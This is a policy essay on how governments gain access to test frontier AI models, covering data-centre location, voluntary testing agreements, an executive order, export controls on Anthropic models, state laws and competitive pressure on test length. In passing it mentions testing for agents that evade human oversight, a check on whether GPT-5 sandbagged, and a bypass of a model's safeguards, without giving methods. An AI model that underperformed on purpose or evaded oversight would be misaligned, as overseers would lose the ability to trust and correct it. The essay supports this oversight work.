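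None of this supports giving testers the weights. AISI's agents reached the internet because of how AISI had set up the test. A local copy of the model would have needed the same precautions, and AISI would also have had to guard the copy itself.

The incidents could still reduce outside testers' freedom. In August, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party tests, including how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and when a test must stop. The review is sensible, but a network attack test is less realistic without internet access, and OpenAI will decide how much realism to allow. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now appear earlier, during development, when outsiders normally can't yet access the model.

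### Four things a state can host

If the weights stay on the developer's computers, the location of those computers and of the people who control them matters. What a state gains depends on whether it hosts headquarters, research teams, training data centres or data centres that only run finished models.

The executives who can approve a test or delay a release work at the developer's headquarters. Officials from the host state can meet them at short notice and show them classified evidence in a secure room, which is hard to do over a video link. Hosting the headquarters also gives the state legal powers over the company, which the next section covers. But there may be very little to inspect on site, since a head office can consist of desks and meeting rooms, with the nearest copy of the weights a thousand kilometres away.

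Researchers know the model and can usually reach the company's internal systems from their desks, wherever the machines are. Being nearby doesn't give a government that access, because employees may show only what their employer allows, but it can help the government hire them. In February 2024, AISI said that it had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford. Three months later, it announced an office in San Francisco. An outside government can therefore get some of the benefit of being close to researchers by opening an office near them.

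**Training data centres** produce the weights. They also hold unfinished snapshots of the model and training records, which outside testers rarely see. The host state controls the land, the roads and often the electricity supply, so it could shut the site down fairly easily. Testing the model against the developer's will would be harder, because the weights may be encrypted and spread over thousands of chips, and the engineers with the passwords may be on another continent. Officials who seized the building might not get a working model.

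Even a data centre that only runs models needs their weights, so each of these sites contains at least one copy. Developers' weights are therefore already in many buildings, some of them abroad, but developers refuse to give up control over the machines that hold the copies. Unless the developer also uses these sites for internal work, they usually get a model around its release, which is late for a pre-release test. Being close to a site doesn't help a tester either, because a signal takes only a fraction of a second to cross an ocean, and that delay hardly matters in a test that runs for hours.

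### American data centres abroad

The data centres that American companies build overseas are a hard case because they are located in one state but controlled by a company in another. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains why more of them are likely. In some parts of the United States, connecting to the power grid can take years, and local opposition is growing. Other countries offer cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies. Companies also like to process requests close to their users to reduce delay. Training doesn't depend on distance in the same way, so it can be done wherever there is enough power. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

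Brookings sees several risks in this for the United States. Local law may let a host government demand data or changes to how a site operates. A company that has spent billions on a site can't easily leave, which gives the host leverage in a dispute. The buildings are also hard to defend. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East.

For a Gulf government, the first two dangers are opportunities. It could make early access to new models a condition of a building permit, and would have the most leverage if the site was used for training or for the developer's own research. But it would still be bargaining for a connection to the model and the developer's cooperation, as a government without a data centre would. Trying to take more by force would probably deter other investors. Brookings presents its paper as the start of a research project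 and does not estimate how likely any of this is. It received funding for the work from Google.org, the philanthropic arm of Google, which builds such sites.

### Google DeepMind in London

Britain, by contrast, hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters and many of its researchers, but DeepMind's American parent owns the computers. The British government tests DeepMind's models by agreement, not as a matter of course, so hosting the people is not enough to guarantee access. In December 2025, AISI announced a new research memorandum with DeepMind that expanded their existing partnership.

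Being in London probably helps, because researchers and officials can meet without a ten-hour flight and some of them used to be colleagues. It is hard to say how much, since AISI has also tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco. The need for a memorandum also suggests that hosting a developer's researchers isn't enough to secure a test. A state that hosts the researchers but not the machines would also be badly placed if the parent company moved a sensitive project to California, because the people in London could lose access to it in an afternoon.

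### Where the computing power is

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's computing power for developing and running frontier AI systems. The figure describes control, which can differ from location. A data centre that an American company runs in Abu Dhabi may add to American control while using Emirati land and electricity.

Frontier weights could spread to more countries faster than control over them does. Brookings cites a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that from 2027, running models will need more energy than training them. If so, companies will have more reason to build data centres near their users, and more countries will have frontier weights on their territory. But in August 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI judged it unclear whether this shift will happen, partly because higher demand might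 lead developers to train still larger models. Most of the new hosts would also get data centres that only run finished models, which are the least useful kind for pre-release testing.

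## What a host state can permit, forbid and demand

A state can reach the offices, staff and machines of a developer it hosts, but it needs legal authority to do much with them. The United States hosts most of the leading developers, and its authority over them depends partly on their consent, partly on a statute that Congress wrote to control exports, and partly on state legislatures.

### CAISI's agreements

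In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, both companies had renegotiated them to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce secretary's instructions. The agreements also allow tests after release and related research.

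The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* counts these five companies as all the major frontier labs, but this leaves out Meta. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was still urging Meta to join in late June.

The agreements give CAISI considerable access for testing. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none, so CAISI can test whether the models would help with biological weapons or automated hacking, or act as agents that would be hard to control.

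The agreements give CAISI almost no legal power. A company can withdraw whenever it likes, and CAISI can't subpoena documents or delay a release. If it found that a model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer could still launch on schedule. The Next Web suggests that companies take part partly to head off stricter rules, since several draft bills would make evaluation compulsory. That is plausible, but this incentive lasts only while Congress looks likely to pass one of them.

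### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a system for reviewing the most capable models. The Treasury leads the group with the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA.

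Part of their job was to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations. A model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreement. The order doesn't name CAISI, and it mentions CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only as the channel through which the lead agencies consult the Commerce secretary.

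The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order allows developers to attach conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. These conditions protect the developer, but they could also limit what American officials may tell an allied government about test results.

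The order gives the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners". It sets no interval between the partners' access and the public launch. Summaries of the order disagree about the length of the government's head start. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note published the day after the signing, puts the government's access 30 days before public release.

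Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order's text, the government's access could begin on 1 September, 61 days before the public launch. Under the law firm's reading, it would begin on 2 October, a day after the partners got the model. The phrase "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that offered the government three days of access would still be within the terms.

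The confusion may come from an earlier draft of the order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in May that the draft asked developers to share models at least 90 days before public release. Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but did not, because he thought it would hurt American competitiveness. The final order changed the period from at least 90 days to at most 30, and also changed the event that ends it.

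The order's section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. But a clause near the end of the order preserves any authority that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days after the order.

### How the government has carried out the order

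The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with a group of companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

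The administration showed the framework only to participating companies, so uninvited developers had to decide whether to opt in without knowing its terms. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was unclear who the trusted partners were. An allied government therefore could not tell whether its testers might qualify as partners. This uncertainty mattered more after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September.

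A decent argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that developers could train their models to stay just below a published threshold, and adversaries would learn which capabilities worry the NSA. But this argument doesn't cover the whole framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework, and that policymakers had expected to see the details. As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

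Outsiders therefore can't check how many models the government has received under the framework, or how long it has had them. The clearest public sign of the new approach predates the framework. In late June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government and then, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company didn't consider this process quite optimal. OpenAI delayed the full launch, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

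On 30 September, the White House added another voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after meeting the president. It calls for independent audits and strong internal controls but has no means of enforcement, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" but still opposed federal legislation.

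### From controls on weights to the letter of 12 June

American export law requires companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software and technical information to foreigners. For years it affected AI mainly through restrictions on advanced chips. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that extended it to model weights. The rule, released on 13 January, also covered large clusters of AI chips, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

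The controls applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies got preferential treatment, countries under arms embargoes faced near-total restrictions, and the rest faced caps on imported computing power. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it.

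If the rule had survived, it would have affected a foreign government that wanted its own copy of a covered model. It probably wouldn't have affected one that tested the model over a remote connection, because the weights would have stayed on the developer's computers. The action against Anthropic in June 2026 went further than the rule.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday 12 June, it received a letter signed by the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. In export law, a "foreign person" is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent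 resident, and any organisation incorporated abroad.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without consulting the public. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

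Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow. After two weeks of tests, it reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models,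 some of them made by other companies, so the claim is fairly easy to check.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations, while the company negotiated wider access for its other partners. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

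As written, the letter of 12 June would have barred AISI, as well as ordinary customers, from using either model without a licence. AISI had finished its pre-release tests by then, and there is no public sign that the letter interrupted any. But "is informed" letters are not limited to products already on sale. If the Commerce Department is right about its powers, it could send one while a foreign institute is testing an unreleased model.

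The episode also raises questions about the host state's own testing. Anthropic says the US government, AISI and private groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Three days after the launch, the government restricted the model over a weakness that a company had reported. Either the pre-release tests missed the weakness or the testers thought it minor. Anthropic says CAISI later examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which suggests different parts of the Commerce Department applied different standards.

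### Whether remote use of a model is an export

The department's power over remote testing depends on the disputed meaning of "release" in the export regulations. Under those regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a company lets a Canadian engineer in California read controlled source code, it has legally exported the code to Canada. The dispute is over whether Anthropic also releases controlled technology or source code when the same engineer types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer.

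Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access probably isn't an export, because the user sees text but not the weights, architecture or code. In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown also cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have long read as putting remote use of software outside export control. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

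The government's best reply is that if foreign users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, training an imitation on the model's answers, then access to the model starts to look like access to the technology. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed export rule. It is hard to see why slow and imperfect extraction should count for a model when it doesn't count for other software.

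Rozenshtein suggests another possibility, that the export is the model's answer, which the user plainly receives. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer explaining how to carry out a cyber attack could meet that definition. This argument is cleverer, but it doesn't fit the letter, which named the two models and did not mention particular outputs.

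The two legal grounds stated in the letter also have problems. The first is a provision on military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, but the letter used it to restrict users everywhere. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This section seems to fit the case better, but the department still had to show that giving someone access to a model is an export.

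Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard essay found the legal backing novel and uncertain. They disagree less than this suggests, because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and also doubted that remote use is an export. On balance, the law seems to favour Anthropic's users. One user, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court is less likely to settle the legal question in that case.

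The legal position is much firmer for weights. Both essays treat them as technology in the ordinary sense, so handing them to a foreigner is very probably a release, although without the 2025 rule the government would have to impose a new control before it could restrict that release. An outside government's legal position is therefore strongest when it sends prompts over a remote connection and weakest when it asks for a copy of the model. Inspecting activations or gradients probably falls in between, since it shows the tester part of how the model works. The law gives the host state most control over the kinds of access that make a tester least dependent on the developer.

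### State laws and internal deployment

Some American states have gone further than the federal government in imposing compulsory duties. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT, examines both laws, with particular attention to models that a company uses only in-house.

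The California and New York laws are nearly identical on internal use. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review those assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, it must send state officials a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. It must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In both states, the deadline is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

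This is more than federal law requires, but Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses. Neither law defines "extensively", so it isn't clear whether a model meets that standard when 50 engineers use it, when it writes half the company's code, or only when the company says so. The officials get a summary without the underlying test data and can't check it independently. The developer also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. A company could retrain an internal model every day in February, treat each change as too small to disclose, and have a substantially different model by March.

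Quarterly reports are also slow for this industry. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to public announcement in 42 days, so a similar model could go through its whole internal phase between two reports.

The laws differ in other ways. New York makes large developers register and renew every two years, so officials know which companies to watch but not which models those companies run. California protects certain employees who report dangers, and the New York act has no equivalent. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

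Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). An auditor may notice things that a company's own summary leaves out. But these audits are not government tests, and the first are still more than a year away.

None of this gives California, New York or Illinois the right to run a model. California probably has more frontier AI researchers than any other place on earth, but it receives only documents from their employers. Even that could change if Congress overrides the states. On 2 June, OpenAI proposed writing the three state laws into federal law and then barring states from regulating the subject themselves, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal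 would also strengthen CAISI.

### China's filing rules

China, the other main host state, made assessing models a legal duty earlier. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this includes providers of general-purpose chatbots. Article 19 lets officials inspect a service and requires the provider to explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help.

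A February 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes what an assessment involves. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90% of the model's answers have to be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should decline. The provider can run these tests itself or hire someone else to do it.

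The questions mostly concern content, such as threats to state power, ethnic hatred, discrimination and breaches of privacy. An official would learn a lot from the answers about what a chatbot says about the Communist Party, but very little about whether it could hack into a power company. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Measures therefore do not cover a Chinese developer's internal use of its best model, much as most American rules do not cover internal use by American developers.

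China has legal powers over developers that the American government lacks, but it uses them mainly to control speech. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China also has its own export controls, which it could use to restrict foreigners' access to future models from its companies.

### Forbidding compared with demanding

The American record suggests that Washington has shown more power to stop others from seeing a model than legal power to require a test of its own. A single letter cut off every customer in the world from two models within hours. No federal statute requires a developer to submit a model for testing, and the June order expressly declines to create such a duty. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers of very large models to notify the government before training and to share their own safety test results, but he did not ask for the models either. Trump rescinded that order when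 he returned to office.

The objection is that a government able to shut down a company's best product hardly needs a testing law. As RUSI remarks, the state can also command what companies offer voluntarily. The terms on which Anthropic got its models back support this. According to Sobhan, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls recorded the company's agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. In it, Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls. On the same day, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help the testers and significant computing power.

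Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since Anthropic had worked with American testers for almost two years. But other developers were watching, and OpenAI accepted the request to restrict GPT-5.6 exactly two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, which suggests that the letter had some influence. In practice, the power to forbid can lead to a good deal of testing, whatever the law requires.

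The threat of an export directive is still an unreliable substitute for a law. A developer could challenge the directive in court with a fair chance of winning. It could also start checking its users' nationality, so that it would lose only its foreign customers under a future order. A long ban would hurt the government too, by damaging confidence in the American AI industry. The threat also has little force against a company that keeps a model in-house, because its American researchers could carry on as before. The order could lock out their foreign colleagues, some of whom might be the people best able to fix the problem.

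Congress could grant the missing power. Kwon and Casper describe a September 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, and would prohibit release if the developer didn't comply. Even this bill has a gap, because the prohibition would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody. By the end of September 2026, Congress was at an impasse on AI legislation.

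Opposition from developers doesn't fully explain the impasse. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier for a power to stop models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky.

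## How competition between developers limits outside testing

Anthropic wants a law that would let the government block unsafe models, yet it has sometimes given outside testers a week or less with a new model. Competition is part of the reason. A developer that waits for test results gives its rivals time to launch first. Testing also takes computing power and staff away from products and research, and testers who see several companies' models could pass secrets between those companies. Offering early access can win a developer contracts and favour, mostly from its own government, so it has less reason to give other governments access.

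### What a delay costs

METR's time horizons are like AISI's, but give the length of task a model completes 50% of the time instead of 80%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months (109.6 days). At that rate, they grow by 2^(d/109.6) − 1 over a delay of d days. The table applies this formula to the three periods that officials and companies discussed for the American executive order of June 2026. The last column uses a slower rate of one doubling every 131 days, which METR (2026) estimated in January.

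| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 8% |
| 30 days | 21% | 17% |
| 90 days | 77% | 61% |

METR's estimates of how fast time horizons are growing seem fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3.

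It is harder to say what 21% means for difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Above 30 minutes, equal multiples of task length correspond more closely to equal increases in difficulty. The table is therefore reasonable for comparing delays for today's models, but not for comparing today's progress with that of a few years ago.

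These percentages measure how fast the whole field moves, not what a single company loses by waiting. While outsiders test a finished model, the developer's researchers can keep working, often using that model in-house, so the next model need not arrive any later. The company loses a month of sales and perhaps some customers to rivals. If it launched every model 30 days late, its best product would always have a time horizon about 17% shorter than it could have had (1 − 1/1.21), but this gap wouldn't grow from one release to the next. If all its rivals waited 30 days too, it would lose very little ground to them.

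How much a developer loses by delaying a release depends mostly on how close the race is, and in autumn 2026 it was very close. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October, when only selected users had access. Three weeks later, Gemini 4 Neon scored a point higher than Carbon but ranked third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If Google had delayed Carbon by 30 days, it would have launched behind both models.

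This pace also strains testers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. A tester who spent that long on each of Google's four models would have been working on about two at any given time. But Neon was a small step up from Carbon, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for minor updates. Fully testing only the larger steps would take much less of a developer's time than fully testing every model.

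### Computing power, staff and secrets

A developer that runs an unreleased model for a tester can't use the same chips for customers or research, and research is becoming a more valuable use of them. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, which could run on those chips, produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work.

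Still, there is little public evidence that competition for chips has cut tests short. At the prices AISI paid in November, even a thousand runs on its hardest network would cost $168,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Computing capacity might matter more in the last days before a launch, when the developer is running its own tests and preparing for customers. On the day Anthropic got its models back, it promised significant computing power to its American government partners, which suggests that developers treat capacity as something to bargain with.

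The demand on staff time is better documented. *Expanding External Access* points out that a longer evaluation needs employees to oversee it, and that the people who know how to set up secure access may have no time to do so. It recommends that the developer appoint a single liaison to coordinate the evaluation, as companies in other industries do, and that both sides follow the emerging standards for AI evaluations to spend less time negotiating terms. Neither measure would free up the engineers who can explain an odd result, and those engineers are probably busy fixing the model shortly before a launch.

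Developers fear leaks because the same few groups test models from several competing companies, and what they learn from one could help another. A tester might notice that one company's agents recover from errors in an unusual way, and later suggest something similar to a rival without meaning to reveal anything. *Expanding External Access* calls this a transfer of tacit knowledge and considers leaks by testers possible but unlikely. It recommends confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and giving testers only the information they need for their part of the work.

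Even when a developer trusts a tester with its secrets, it may not let the tester publish them. In autumn 2026, METR had a high level of access to examine how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had negotiated the right to disclose which of them depended on redacted material. A foreign government that reads the assessment therefore learns what METR concluded but cannot check much of the reasoning.

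Developers can also see governments as competitors. RUSI mentions a coalition of British companies, including the defence firm BAE Systems, that plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain. If the project succeeds, an American developer might hesitate to show AISI how its models work internally. There is no sign that this has happened, but a government that wants both a national developer and deep access to foreign developers' models will need to keep its developer well separated from that access.

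### How long testers have had

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report, says that the cut applied to both OpenAI's staff and outside groups, and that the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change reckless, and some researchers inside the company said it no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

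The six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 is probably too high a standard for judging later testing periods. OpenAI had few serious rivals then, and evaluators had to invent many of their methods as they worked. By 2025, they could run a set of automated tests in a few days. But the reports also described fewer resources and less thorough work, which better tools don't justify.

Anthropic's record from the same year is similar. *Expanding External Access* notes, citing the company's system cards, that outside evaluators got one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the time the EU's code recommends. With one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find only the obvious weaknesses. They can run public benchmarks and standard attacks, but rarely have time to build tools for the particular model or repeat a test that went wrong.

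Although OpenAI had reportedly cut its testers' time, it later gave one of them, METR, more information than before. Four months after the Financial Times story, OpenAI released GPT-5, which METR had tested beforehand. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls this evaluation a big step forward. METR used an automated review of the model's reasoning to check whether GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose, and judged this unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions to establish whether anything about the model or the test could make the results misleading.

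By November 2026, the time testers got still varied a great deal, even for a single model. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for 18 days before its final report, while AISI tested it for four, a fifth of the period in the EU's code. Four days were enough to show that the model could break into AISI's hardest network, because AISI had already spent five months building that network. If the model had failed, four days would have been much less adequate, because AISI would have needed time to try other prompts, tools and budgets before it could say anything reassuring.

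It is fairly clear that outside tests are often short, but less clear that competition is the reason. The Financial Times attributed OpenAI's cuts to testing time to the race with its rivals. Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so a tester who starts 20 business days early may examine a version quite different from the one that customers get. Competition contributes to this problem too, because a company under less pressure could stop changing the finished model for a month and then release the version that outsiders had tested.

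### Ninety, thirty or fourteen days

When the American government drafted the June order, it had to decide how many days of delay were acceptable. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports that the draft Trump rejected on 21 May allowed 90 days of government access, that some industry officials wanted 14, and that the signed order allows 30.

Accounts of the draft order differ on whether the review was mandatory and on what the 90-day limit meant. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory 90-day review. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a voluntary one that would have started at least 90 days before release. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, based on a copy of the draft, describes voluntary access for up to 90 days. BGR's account agrees with Gizmodo's, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order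 on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. The draft review was therefore almost certainly voluntary, and the companies' main gain was a shorter maximum access period.

Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it, according to SiliconANGLE. The Next Web reports that companies that opposed it argued that compulsory tests would slow American innovation and set a precedent for government control over releases, and that Chinese firms faced no equivalent requirement. China does make its developers assess their chatbots, as the previous section described, but mainly for forbidden content, so the companies had a point about dangerous capabilities. Trump gave much the same reason for postponing the order. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to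 get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026).

Executives also raised a practical objection. Several told WIRED that they might not be ready to share models 90 days ahead, according to Puresource News. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after the first version went into internal use. To give the government a full 90 days, it would have had to delay the announcement by 48 days or hand over an unfinished snapshot. Early snapshots are worth testing, but the government would still have needed to test the finished model.

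*This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump approved the order once he felt that enough of the industry had accepted the 30-day period. RUSI asks whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable", and the account of the signing suggests the latter. Even so, 30 days fits fairly well with the timetable that AISI published in 2024. Fourteen days would cover the automated tests, including checking and reporting, but leave no time to follow up a worrying result. Thirty days would leave time for a week or two of specialist work, though perhaps not for full expert red-teaming or studies with human participants.

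Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window only a minor win for the industry because most of what companies had complained about remained. Companies still worried, for instance, that the voluntary system would later become mandatory.

### When a common rule helps

Developers might accept longer tests if they could be sure their rivals would do the same. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between a long outside test (30 days) and a short one (a few days). The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for now.

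| | B chooses a long test | B chooses a short test |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses a long test** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A chooses a short test** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both developers choose long tests, neither falls behind and both are less likely to release something dangerous, so each gets a payoff of 4. A developer that launches early while its rival waits gains customers but runs a greater risk of a disaster, so it gets 3 and the rival gets 1. If both launch early, they split the market and both run the greater risk, so each gets 2.

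If A expects B to run a long test, A does best by running a long test too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3). If A expects a short test, it does best with a short one (2 rather than 1). Both developers can therefore settle into short tests even though each would prefer that they both tested for longer. With these payoffs, A should choose the long test only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game because the problem is the players' lack of confidence in each other. A common rule solves this problem with very little punishment, provided each developer can see that the other is complying.

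But suppose launching first is more lucrative, so that a developer that hurries alone gets 5 instead of 3. A short test is now the better choice whatever the other developer does, although both would be better off if both tested for longer. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test for longer won't solve it, since each developer gains by breaking its word, so the rule needs a penalty. Here, a penalty of more than 1 for a short test makes the long test the better choice in both columns.

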